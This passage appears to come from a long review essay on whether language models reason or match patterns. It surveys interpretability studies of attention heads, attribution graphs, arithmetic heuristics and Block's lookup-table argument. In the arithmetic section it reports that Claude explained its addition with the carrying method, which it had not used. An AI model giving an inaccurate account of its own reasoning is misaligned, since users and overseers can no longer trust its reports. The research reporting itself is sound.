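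Most of the analysis concerns Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta with 70 billion weights. One puzzle consists of two complete examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and the start of a third, "ks ixe". The examples follow the pattern ABA, so the next token should be "ks". The model solved 95% of such puzzles.

The proposed explanation depends on a detail of attention heads. At each position, a head computes three lists of numbers, which researchers call the query, the key and the value. The better the query at position i matches the key at an earlier position j, the more weight the head gives to position j. The head then adds up the values using those weights:

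output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here a_ij is the weight on position j, and v_j is the value at that position. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what that information is. A head can therefore find a position by its token and copy something other than the token.

According to Yang and colleagues, *symbol abstraction heads* in the early layers do this. The query at the second "iac" matches the key at the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. But the value at the first "iac" carries mainly its position in the example, not its identity. The third position therefore receives roughly "same as the first token", which makes its token an A. The second "ptest" receives the same information, although "ptest" and "iac" are different tokens. In an ABB example, the third token would match the second, and the head would mark it as a B.

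*Symbolic induction heads* in the middle layers then predict the next role. When the model has to produce the third token of the third example, these heads give most weight to the third tokens of the two earlier examples. The values there carry the role A, so the heads output A but do not yet specify a token.

*Retrieval heads* in the later layers turn the role back into a token. Their query carries A, which matches the key at "ks", the token with that role in the unfinished example. The value at "ks" carries the token itself, so the model outputs "ks". This works only if the model has already linked "ks" to the role A. Yang and colleagues assume this link, following earlier research on how models track which attribute belongs to which object.

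Researchers already knew of a simpler mechanism, the ordinary induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This doesn't solve the puzzle, because "ks" and "ixe" have no earlier occurrences. Across all the heads in Llama 3.1 70B, the scores used to identify ordinary and symbolic induction heads correlated at only 0.11, so the two mechanisms seem to use different heads.

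### Evidence that the model uses the roles

To test whether heads carry roles, Yang and colleagues exchanged activations between two prompts with the same answer, "ks". One was the ABA prompt above. The other swapped the first two tokens of each sequence, giving "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks", so it follows the pattern ABB. The third token of each example is the same in both prompts.

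The researchers took a head's activations at those third tokens in the ABB prompt and inserted them into the run on the ABA prompt. As with "cat dog dog" and "dog cat dog", only activations that carry the role should change the answer. Here they would shift it towards "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both original prompts. Such a shift is hard to explain as the transfer of a stored answer.

They ran this exchange on 200 prompts, half in each direction, and repeated it at the final position to find symbolic induction heads. To find retrieval heads, they used two ABA prompts that differed only in the order of the last two tokens. They measured the effects in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. For example, if the logit for "ks" exceeds the logit for "ixe" by 4 before the exchange and by 1 afterwards, the effect is 3.

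As expected, exchanging roles mattered at the third tokens in early layers and at the final position in middle layers, and exchanging tokens mattered at the final position in later layers. Single heads had modest effects, up to about 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads and about 1 for the other two types, where an effect of 1 multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 2.7. The mechanism is therefore spread over many heads. When the researchers switched off heads in order of their effect, strongest first, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the weakest heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of the model's roughly 5,000 heads to do as much damage.

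The attention weights also largely fit the account. At the third token of an example, symbol abstraction heads gave most weight to the first token under ABA and to the second under ABB.

Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which the same token had different roles and different tokens had the same role. An output that encodes roles should be similar for any two tokens in role A, while one that encodes tokens should be similar wherever the token is the same. The table shows how strongly the observed similarities correlated with each prediction.

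| Type of head | Correlation with roles | Correlation with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of symbol abstraction heads evidently also carry some information about tokens. To check whether they contain a signal independent of the tokens too, the researchers trained a probe to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens and tested it on a completely different set. The probe was more than 98% accurate for both these heads and symbolic induction heads.

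Yang and colleagues also tested twelve other open models. With ten examples in the prompt, all the models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families were almost perfectly accurate, and all had the three types of head in the expected order. The four versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The method would be less convincing if it had also found these heads in the models that did poorly.

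Size alone may not explain the difference. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, and the smallest Gemma 2 that passed has about 2 billion. Al-Saeedi and Härmä report in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) that a model with only two layers learned abstract templates after training on sequences that followed them. The training data probably matters a good deal, as it did for Li and Webb's networks.

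These findings bear on an older dispute in cognitive science. Some researchers, including Gary Marcus, had argued that a neural network would need built-in machinery for handling symbols in order to reason abstractly as people do. Yang and colleagues' results count against that claim, since nobody designed these heads to represent roles. Transformers do have a helpful feature built in, though, because every attention head matches positions separately from the content it copies. The results also give some support to the researchers' related claim that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind.

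How abstract the roles are remains uncertain. In the 2026 work on a "latent symbolic circuit", two of the three models also seemed to have a component tied to particular words. Yang and colleagues leave open whether models carry out symbolic operations exactly or only approximate them. They point out that people's reasoning also depends on its content, so an imperfectly abstract mechanism would not by itself distinguish models from people.

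### From Dallas to Austin

The ABA puzzle is artificial, but researchers at Anthropic have found intermediate variables in answers to ordinary questions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could have inferred Texas and then its capital, or memorized a similar sentence.

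Single neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the feed-forward parts of Claude with 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They then used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested the graph's predictions by changing the corresponding activations in Claude.

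For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features weakened, and Claude named other state capitals. They then ran a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

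Claude may well have memorized that Austin is the capital of Texas, as most people who know it have. The swap shows that the second step uses the result of the first, and that it still works when that result is changed. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two steps. The swap needed stronger changes when the replacement for Texas was not a US state, which may mean that the second step is less general than "find the capital of this place".

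Another experiment changed a relation and the concept it applies to separately. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and many of the same features were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude produced a synonym in the language of each question. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", Claude produced the opposite of "hot". This comes close to the definition of structure, with one variable for the relation and another for the element. However, the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal activation, well outside the model's usual state.

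### A rhyme word before its line

Lindsey and colleagues used rhyming couplets to test whether a model that produces one token at a time can prepare for a word it will need later. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that Claude wrote most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and picked a suitable word at the end.

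Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. They affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line so that it led to "habit". In another poem, which began with a silver moon casting its light, Claude's second line originally ended in "night". When the researchers activated "green" at the line break, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They activated either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, making the change at any other token had no effect.

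This is good evidence that a variable for a later word can shape the words before it. It is weaker evidence that prediction alone produces such variables, because commercial models like Claude are trained further after they learn to predict text. Features for a planned word also appeared in only about half of the poems examined. In the others, either the replacement model lacked the relevant features or Claude wrote without a planned ending.

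Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They published successful cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe the cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, so we can't infer from them how often Claude works this way.

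Attribution graphs also hold the attention weights fixed, so they don't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. In the "small" example, an important step seems to work by changing those weights. Yang and colleagues studied attention heads directly and so covered some of what the graphs leave out, but in different models and on a different task.

### From a three-token rule to open-ended reasoning

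The ABA circuit shows that a trained network can represent roles and use them. Claiming that the same mechanism supports reasoning in general would go much further. The puzzle gives two solved examples of the rule, the answer is already in the prompt, and the only relation that matters is whether two tokens are the same. By contrast, someone diagnosing a broken machine has to decide which relations matter and may have to think of a cause nobody has mentioned.

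Yang and colleagues moved towards harder tasks, using letter strings and verbal analogies. After "impoverished : poor" and "courageous : brave", the correct match for "lazy" is a synonym, such as "idle". After "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", the correct match for "energetic" is an opposite, which can also be "idle". Because the two prompts share an answer, swapping activations between them can separate the relation from the word. They found the same three stages in both kinds of analogy.

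But the heads that mattered for verbal analogies were often different from those that mattered for the other tasks, and some correlations between their scores were negative. The last stage must also work somewhat differently, because "idle" does not appear in the prompt for a head to copy. The model seems to have several computations arranged in a similar way, rather than one general mechanism for abstract reasoning.

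A model can also have this circuit and still reason badly elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B has all three types of head, while its close predecessor, Llama 3 8B, wrongly subtracted the five small kiwis in the test by Mirzadeh and colleagues. These results are compatible because a model can represent the roles in a pattern without being able to identify which statements in a word problem are relevant.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reviewed research on abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They argue that researchers should look for a compact internal mechanism that explains an ability, and check that changing the mechanism changes the behaviour. In their view, the work of Yang and colleagues and a few similar studies begin to do this for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 in an earlier catalogue remain untested in this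 way.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a natural place to look for a general procedure, because children learn one at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", and swapped activations between problems to find the components that affected the answer.

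When Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside this circuit with averages, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. In the later feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of the effect.

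Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activity of these neurons for different pairs of numbers. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raised the logit of the correct answer, 158. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron changed the logits only slightly, but the correct answer usually had the highest logit because many neurons raised it.

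An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. Pythia has saved copies from different stages of training, and in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, these rules already accounted for most of its accuracy. The researchers found no sign that a more general method had come first.

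Llama 3 8B's mistakes also fit this picture. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A solver that subtracted column by column might forget to borrow, but its mistakes would not come from several rules giving the correct answer too little total support.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a robust algorithm and memorization. The models' answers depended causally on variables for properties of the numbers, and the models had not simply stored the answers to individual problems. But the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying or borrowing. Good accuracy on a wide range of problems is therefore not enough to infer that a model has learned the general rule, even when the rule is simple and common in its training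 text.

There are two reasons to be cautious about generalizing this result. The researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, so they could have missed a pattern that people do not easily recognize. The models also treated a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas the school method needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that receive numbers digit by digit might work differently.

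Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a similar way. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimated the sum as roughly 92 and another that used a memorized table of one-digit sums to find that the last digit is 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which appears in its training text, rather than the method it had used.

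Yet Claude also used that table's "6 + 9" entry outside arithmetic problems, such as when it predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" entry with the one for "9 + 9", Claude predicted 1998 instead. The rule covers only the last digit of certain sums, but Claude applied it to a text that had no plus sign and did not state the number 1959.

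## The view that the contrast is mistaken

Some philosophers and psychologists reject the usual assumption in debates about whether models reason or match patterns, which is that the two are different. One argument is that an imitation of reasoning good enough to solve new problems is itself reasoning. Another is that people match patterns too, so pattern matching cannot be what separates models from reasoners. The first argument depends mainly on what we mean by reasoning, and the second depends on experiments.

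### Imitation that solves new problems

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend the argument about imitation. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they recombine words by probability without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think the label suited earlier models but not those trained to write out long intermediate steps, such as o1 and its successors. Developers often start by training such a model on step-by-step solutions written by people, which teaches it what working through a problem looks like. Reinforcement learning then rewards good solutions. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so the reward need not depend on whether the text looks right to a person.

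Unlike a parrot, a model trained this way can use its own text, because each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next. For example, it can write that x = 7, substitute 7 into the equation and, if the two sides differ, try another value.

Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that it can be "purely behavioral". They point out that people often learn to reason by copying others and use shortcuts they don't fully understand. For example, a pupil may learn to divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, and get the right answers for years without knowing why this works. Most of us would still say the pupil worked out the answers.

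Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning is brittle. The models have no experience of the world to check a conclusion against, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Felin and Holweg, whom they discuss at length, argue that people reason from causal expectations about the world, which a system trained only on data cannot form. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people's expectations also come from experience most of the time, and that a different way of reasoning is not necessarily worse.

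Their definition, however, includes a condition that we can't check from correct answers alone. A pupil who copies from a neighbour also gets the answers right, but not through his own intellectual capacity, so we have to know something about how he got them. A model's written steps don't always show how it got its answers. Kempt and Lavie cite research in which meaningless filler tokens sometimes helped a model as much as written reasoning did. In those cases the model needed the extra computation but didn't need to imitate human steps. They also consider whether the written steps might report symbolic processing inside the model, but see little reason so far to believe that they do.

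The idea that performance can settle the matter goes back to Alan Turing. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He acknowledged that a machine might think very differently from a person and so lose the game, but replied that this need not trouble us if a machine can win. Turing therefore meant passing to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. In a 1952 radio interview he added that a jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real person, so that it could not answer "machine" every time.

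### A conversation from a stored table

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would pass Turing's test without thinking. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every remark a judge could open with and stores one sensible reply to each. They do the same for every remark the judge could make next, and so on until the stored conversations are an hour long. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Its success is not luck, because it has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

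Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

He does not require the process to resemble the human one. If Martians traded and argued with us as equals, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent just because their minds turned out to work very differently from ours. He agrees with Kempt and Lavie on this point. He claims only that some processes, such as looking up a stored reply, are too simple to count, and he admits that he can't say exactly what more a process needs.

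One could object that the table does contain the programmers' intelligence. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a fair version of the example must not let sentient beings create the table by acting out the replies. Block answers this kind of worry by arguing that the same table could have arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers, and the machine would be no more intelligent.

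A more obvious problem is the size of the table. It needs a separate entry for every possible history of the conversation, because the right answer to a question like "Why did she do that?" depends on what came before. If the judge can choose among b remarks at each turn, there are bⁿ possible histories after n turns.

Suppose the judge chooses each remark from only 1,000. The machine then needs 1,000 first replies, a million second replies and 10¹² fourth replies, which is already more than the 7 × 10¹⁰ weights of Llama 3.1 70B. At the 27th remark it needs 10⁸¹ replies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. Adding storage hardly helps, because each further remark multiplies the table by 1,000.

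Real judges have far more than 1,000 remarks to choose from. Block makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If just one reply is stored for each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but this still leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ histories.

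### Whether physical limits rescue the test

Block replies that his argument requires only that the lookup-table machine be logically possible, not that anyone could build it. If intelligence were by definition the capacity to give sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. But the description of the machine contains no contradiction. Its table is too large for our universe because of facts about matter and storage, and those facts are not part of what we mean by intelligence.

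A defender of Turing's test could add the condition that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the condition is about what happens inside the machine.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that the table is logically possible and accepts the extra condition, but argues that behaviour can show whether a machine meets it. If a conversation is so long that no table in the universe could cover it, a machine that gets through it reliably must be doing something else. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a table could keep up a conversation. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, a supplement to the paper, assumes storage of one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across.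 Shieber reports in a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, that even with this generous assumption the machine could keep going for only a few seconds.

A judge also sees only a sample of what a machine can do. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If there are many darts and most land on red, most of the board is probably red. He calculates that a machine able to respond sensibly in at most half of all possible cases has a probability below e^(−k/16) of succeeding in more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen cases. For 100 cases, that limit is about 1 in 500.

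This works only if the judge draws cases at random from the whole range. If most of the questions are of familiar kinds, a machine that can handle only those kinds will also pass. Physical limits also rule out only a complete table. Block suggests that a fairly small table combined with tricks borrowed from ELIZA might be enough to perform like an ordinary human. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, looked for keywords in a fixed order of importance. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would pick out "father" and might answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It needed no stored conversations and could respond to sentences nobody had typed before.

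The networks that Li and Webb trained on fixed roles are a clearer example. They solved new puzzles without having stored the answers, yet showed almost no sign of the abstract rule. Solving new problems therefore shows that a system does more than look up stored answers, but not that it uses structure.

Block doubted that even much richer machines would think, such as a computer that worked out someone's replies from a complete theory of that person's psychology. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this doubt went too far. Such a computer would have internal variables for the person's beliefs and aims, and its replies would depend on them, so it would not be a mimic. One can therefore accept Block's argument about the table without denying that a simulation of reasoning could be reasoning, provided that it simulates the process and not just the resulting words.

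Kempt and Lavie could answer that they are describing an ability, which ELIZA and the fixed-role networks plainly lack outside a narrow range. That seems right about the word "reasoning", which people ordinarily use loosely enough to cover a model that solves hard problems by writing out and correcting its steps. But a person who relies on such a model also wants to know what it will do with an unfamiliar problem, and calling its method reasoning does not help them predict that.

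### Everyday scenarios for people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people and language models on problems about everyday events. They contrast pattern matching with the use of a world model, an internal representation of things and how they relate. A world model should give the same answer whichever things are involved. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same is true of a painting. A system that matches patterns responds to the whole situation, so replacing Chicago with a painting may change its answer.

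The researchers wrote 433 short problems in eleven categories. Each has a blank and two options. In the prediction version, the blank is in the outcome, as in "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___", with the options "warmer" and "colder". In the explanation version, the outcome is given and the blank comes earlier. For example, the glass breaks after Ali bumps something, and the options are the lamp and the glass.

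The study gave 55 problems to each of 142 people online and tested 46 models, 42 of which had publicly available weights. People chose the correct option 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of problem.

| Kind of problem | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% |
| An action leaves an object's state as it was | 79% |
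| An action changes an object's position | 88% |
| An action leaves an object's position as it was | 70% |
| In front, behind, left or right: distant landmark | 75% |
| In front, behind, left or right: nearby object | 67% |
| North, south, east or west: distant landmark | 64% |
| North, south, east or west: nearby object | 58% |

Many of the errors came from expecting an action to have an effect when it should have none. People readily saw that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but they often said the same of soup on the table. They did much better on the explanation version of the problem, in which the soup gets colder and they had to say whether it was on the table or the stove. So they could use the relevant fact when the question drew attention to it. Subtracting the five small kiwis in the problem by Mirzadeh and colleagues is a similar mistake, because the solver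 again treats an irrelevant detail as relevant.

Google's open model gemma-4-12b, which has 12 billion weights, matched people most closely and was right 61% of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan subtracted the model's logit for the wrong option from its logit for the right one. They averaged this difference for the prediction and explanation versions of each category, then compared the 22 averages with people's average accuracy. The correlation was 0.89, so the model tended to favour the right option more strongly in the kinds of problem that people found easier.

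This figure comes from the best-matching model, and averages hide differences between individual problems. Within a category, the agreement was only moderate. But even after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and how improbable the text was under GPT-2, the models' answers helped to predict which problems people got wrong.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. The researchers tested a second group and later repeated the problems that people had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

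The researchers then wrote more problems in which only an object changed. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Gemma-4-12b was more sensitive to such changes than people were, and its answers correlated with theirs at 0.40.

The answers about stew may not be mistakes of reasoning. People turn on stoves to heat stew, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to move the pot. A reader is less likely to assume this about coffee, since most people don't heat it on a stove. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the most likely option. They also say that people bring in background knowledge that the text doesn't state. But knowing why someone would turn on a stove is causal knowledge, and a world model that included Ali's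 aims could give the same answers. The compass problems are better evidence, because turning around can't change which way north is, whatever Ali is planning.

### Heads that respond to the relation or the object

Similar answers can come from different processes, so Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models. They studied attention heads, which they also call neurons, to find out whether the human-like answers depended on heads that respond to the relation in a problem, such as "north of", or on heads that respond to its content, such as "painting".

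For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and therefore the correct answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain, which should not affect the answer. They then ran interchange interventions on one head at a time, replacing its activations with those from the altered versions, and measured how far the right option's lead over the wrong one fell, in logits. Suppose the lead starts at 3. If activations from the mountain version lower it to 1, the effect of content is 2. If activations from the "south" version lower it only to 2.5, the effect of the relation is 0.5. They averaged each effect over all the problems and ranked the heads by the difference between the two effects, which in this example is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in favour of content.

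Gemma-4-12b had some attention heads that were sensitive to content and others that were sensitive to the relation. The researchers trained probes to predict people's accuracy from the heads' activations and tested each probe on a problem left out of its training. Probes trained on the most content-sensitive heads predicted accuracy better than those trained on the most relation-sensitive heads. The ten most content-sensitive heads also captured differences between problems of the same kind in eight of the eleven categories.

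To find out which heads the answers depended on, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off more and more of them by setting their outputs to zero. Switching off even a few of the most content-sensitive heads quickly made the models' answers less like people's. Switching off the most relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads chosen at random. The pattern was similar across the 15 models, and it appeared again in gemma-4-12b with the problems that changed only an object. They conclude that the models' answers resemble people's because the models match patterns.

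This is good evidence that the content-sensitive heads contribute to the human-like answers, but it does not show that the relation-sensitive heads contribute little. The content-sensitive heads tend to lie in earlier layers. A model has to identify the objects in a problem before it can relate them, so switching off early heads may also deprive later heads of information they need. The random heads do not fully control for this, because the researchers did not match them by layer. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off either other group, so part of the weaker match with people may reflect a general decline in performance on the problems.

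The relation-sensitive heads may have a small effect because the model relies on them very little, as the researchers think, or because other heads carry the same information and make up for the loss. The latter could happen with the widely spread role heads that Yang and colleagues found. A more direct test would replace the activations of a whole group of relation-sensitive heads with those from the "south" version and check whether the answer changes to match.

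### More accurate models and shared errors

Two of the strongest models in the study did much better than people. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its steps, was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%. Their answers matched people's less closely because the models avoided many of the mistakes people usually make. The evidence about attention heads comes from models that answered more like people, so it doesn't show whether these two work the same way as those models.

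Studdiford and Lupyan reply that they could not inspect these models and cannot draw strong conclusions about them. They think the simplest explanation is that further training has taught the models to form abstractions better suited to the task, rather than more abstract representations. This is possible, but the study does not test it. The explanation also brings their position closer to the view that models have learned structure, since an abstraction that suits these problems would have to keep the relation and leave out the irrelevant object. DeepSeek has released R1's weights, so other researchers could look for such abstractions, although the model's size makes this expensive.

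One sign that R1 shares some of people's difficulties is that it tended to write longer reasoning on problems that people got wrong more often. But this is weak evidence, for the same reason that o1's extra tokens on rare tasks are.

A close match between a model's errors and people's is also limited evidence about how people reason. Language models learn from human text, so a model could reproduce human errors by learning what people tend to write, whatever process led people to make those errors. Studdiford and Lupyan exchanged activations in the models, but nobody can do this in a human brain. Their conclusion that people match patterns therefore depends on the human errors and an analogy between people and models.

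The study weakens one argument for the pattern-matching view. Critics who argue that a model doesn't reason, since irrelevant content affects its accuracy, would have to say the same of most of the people in the study. But this doesn't remove the distinction between structure and surface statistics. Studdiford and Lupyan relied on a version of it when they sorted heads by whether the heads responded to the relation or to the content. Pattern matching in their sense is also broader than the use of surface statistics, since it draws on people's knowledge of the world at several levels of abstraction.

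Studdiford and Lupyan accept that shared errors do not show that people and models both lack structure. They found heads that respond to relations, and they note that people who go wrong about the painting can step back and see their mistake. They argue against treating these errors as failures of performance rather than competence, because momentary lapses would not be so consistent or predictable. But a person can have a rule and still misapply it consistently. Studdiford and Lupyan mention earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could correctly state how to tell even numbers from odd ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said that it was less even than 400.

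## Whether behaviour can separate the two kinds of model

A behavioural test compares answers, so it can separate two models only if they answer some question differently. Suppose that one program multiplies by looking up a table that goes up to 100 × 100, while another calculates. They agree on every product in the table, but only the second can answer 101 × 7. Now suppose that both programs calculate, one by long multiplication and the other by repeated addition. They give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so comparing their answers can't tell them apart.

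The situation with language models is usually like the case of the table. Two models agree on the prompts people have tried, which are a tiny share of the possible ones, and the tester has to find a prompt on which they differ.

### Networks that score the same on ordinary puzzles

Li and Webb came closest to a direct test, because they controlled which shortcuts their training data allowed. Each of their ABA and ABB puzzles gave a three-word example and the first two words of another. Every puzzle used four different words drawn at random, and the two rules were equally common. Most of the networks were transformers with 12 layers and about 90 million weights, the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

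The researchers varied the share of the vocabulary that had a fixed role, A or B, in training, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. At 100%, a network can identify the rule from the third word of an example, because an A word there means ABA and a B word means ABB. It can then ignore whether any two words are the same. Accuracy on ordinary tests was almost perfect at all five levels, so it showed no sign of a difference.

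The difference appeared when Li and Webb swapped the average role signals inside the networks. In ABA puzzles they replaced z with z − e_A + e_B, and in ABB puzzles they did the reverse. They computed the averages separately for each layer from 1,000 puzzles of each kind, and changed all layers at once. The flip rate is the share of puzzles in which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. It fell as the share of words with fixed roles rose, from 98% with none to almost 0% with all.

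The method makes the same correction whatever the third word is, so it works only if the network marks roles in much the same way for all words. A network that marked the B role differently for "dog" and "cup" could use roles and still have a low flip rate. An abstract rule would need a role signal that is independent of the words. A low flip rate is evidence against such a signal, but not against every use of roles.

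### Vocabulary, rules and longer training

Li and Webb also varied three other features of the training data. The vocabulary size matters when comparing the results.

| What they varied | Words in vocabulary | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles, from 200 to 100,000 | 10,000 | near 0% to 100% |
| Words with a fixed role, from 0% to 100% | not stated | 98% to near 0% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 / 100 / 500 | 0% / 5% / close to 100% |
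| Number of rules, from 2 to 10 | 100 | 5% to 95% |

Networks trained on only 200 puzzles failed on new ones, so a behavioural test was enough to expose them. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words solved new puzzles, but their flip rate was only 5% when they first reached 95% accuracy.

The number of possible examples may explain why vocabulary size matters. With 100 words there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of A and B, which gives 19,800 possible examples under the two rules. The training set had two million puzzles, so each example appeared about 100 times and a network could learn them one by one. With 10,000 words there are about 200 million possible examples, and two million puzzles can cover at most 1% of them.

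In networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the change. Network size also mattered. With 50 words, the usual 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A network with two layers and about half a million weights took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network was too small for the statistical shortcut.

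The architecture made much less difference. The transformers developed attention heads that mark roles, like those Yang and colleagues had found in Llama 3.1 70B, but the transformers used a different method to apply the rule to the last two words. The researchers then trained a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention that receives the whole puzzle at once. With 10,000 words, it had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. So a tester can't infer from a network's design whether it has the rule.

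Fixed roles had a weaker effect on a second task. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the network had to answer "tall", the attribute paired with the final name. When each word could be only a name or only an attribute, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%. So even in small networks, the same kind of bias in the data can remove a mechanism on one task and only weaken it on another.

### A shortcut that passes the reversed test

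Li and Webb also looked for a difference in behaviour. They swapped the roles of the fixed words, so that words that had always been A in training became B, and vice versa. This should not affect a network that uses the rule. Transformers with 100 words failed when every word had a fixed role. They passed when no word had one, but then there was nothing to swap. Transformers with larger vocabularies did well whatever the proportion of fixed words. MLPs showed the same pattern, and with 10,000 words they were perfect at every proportion.

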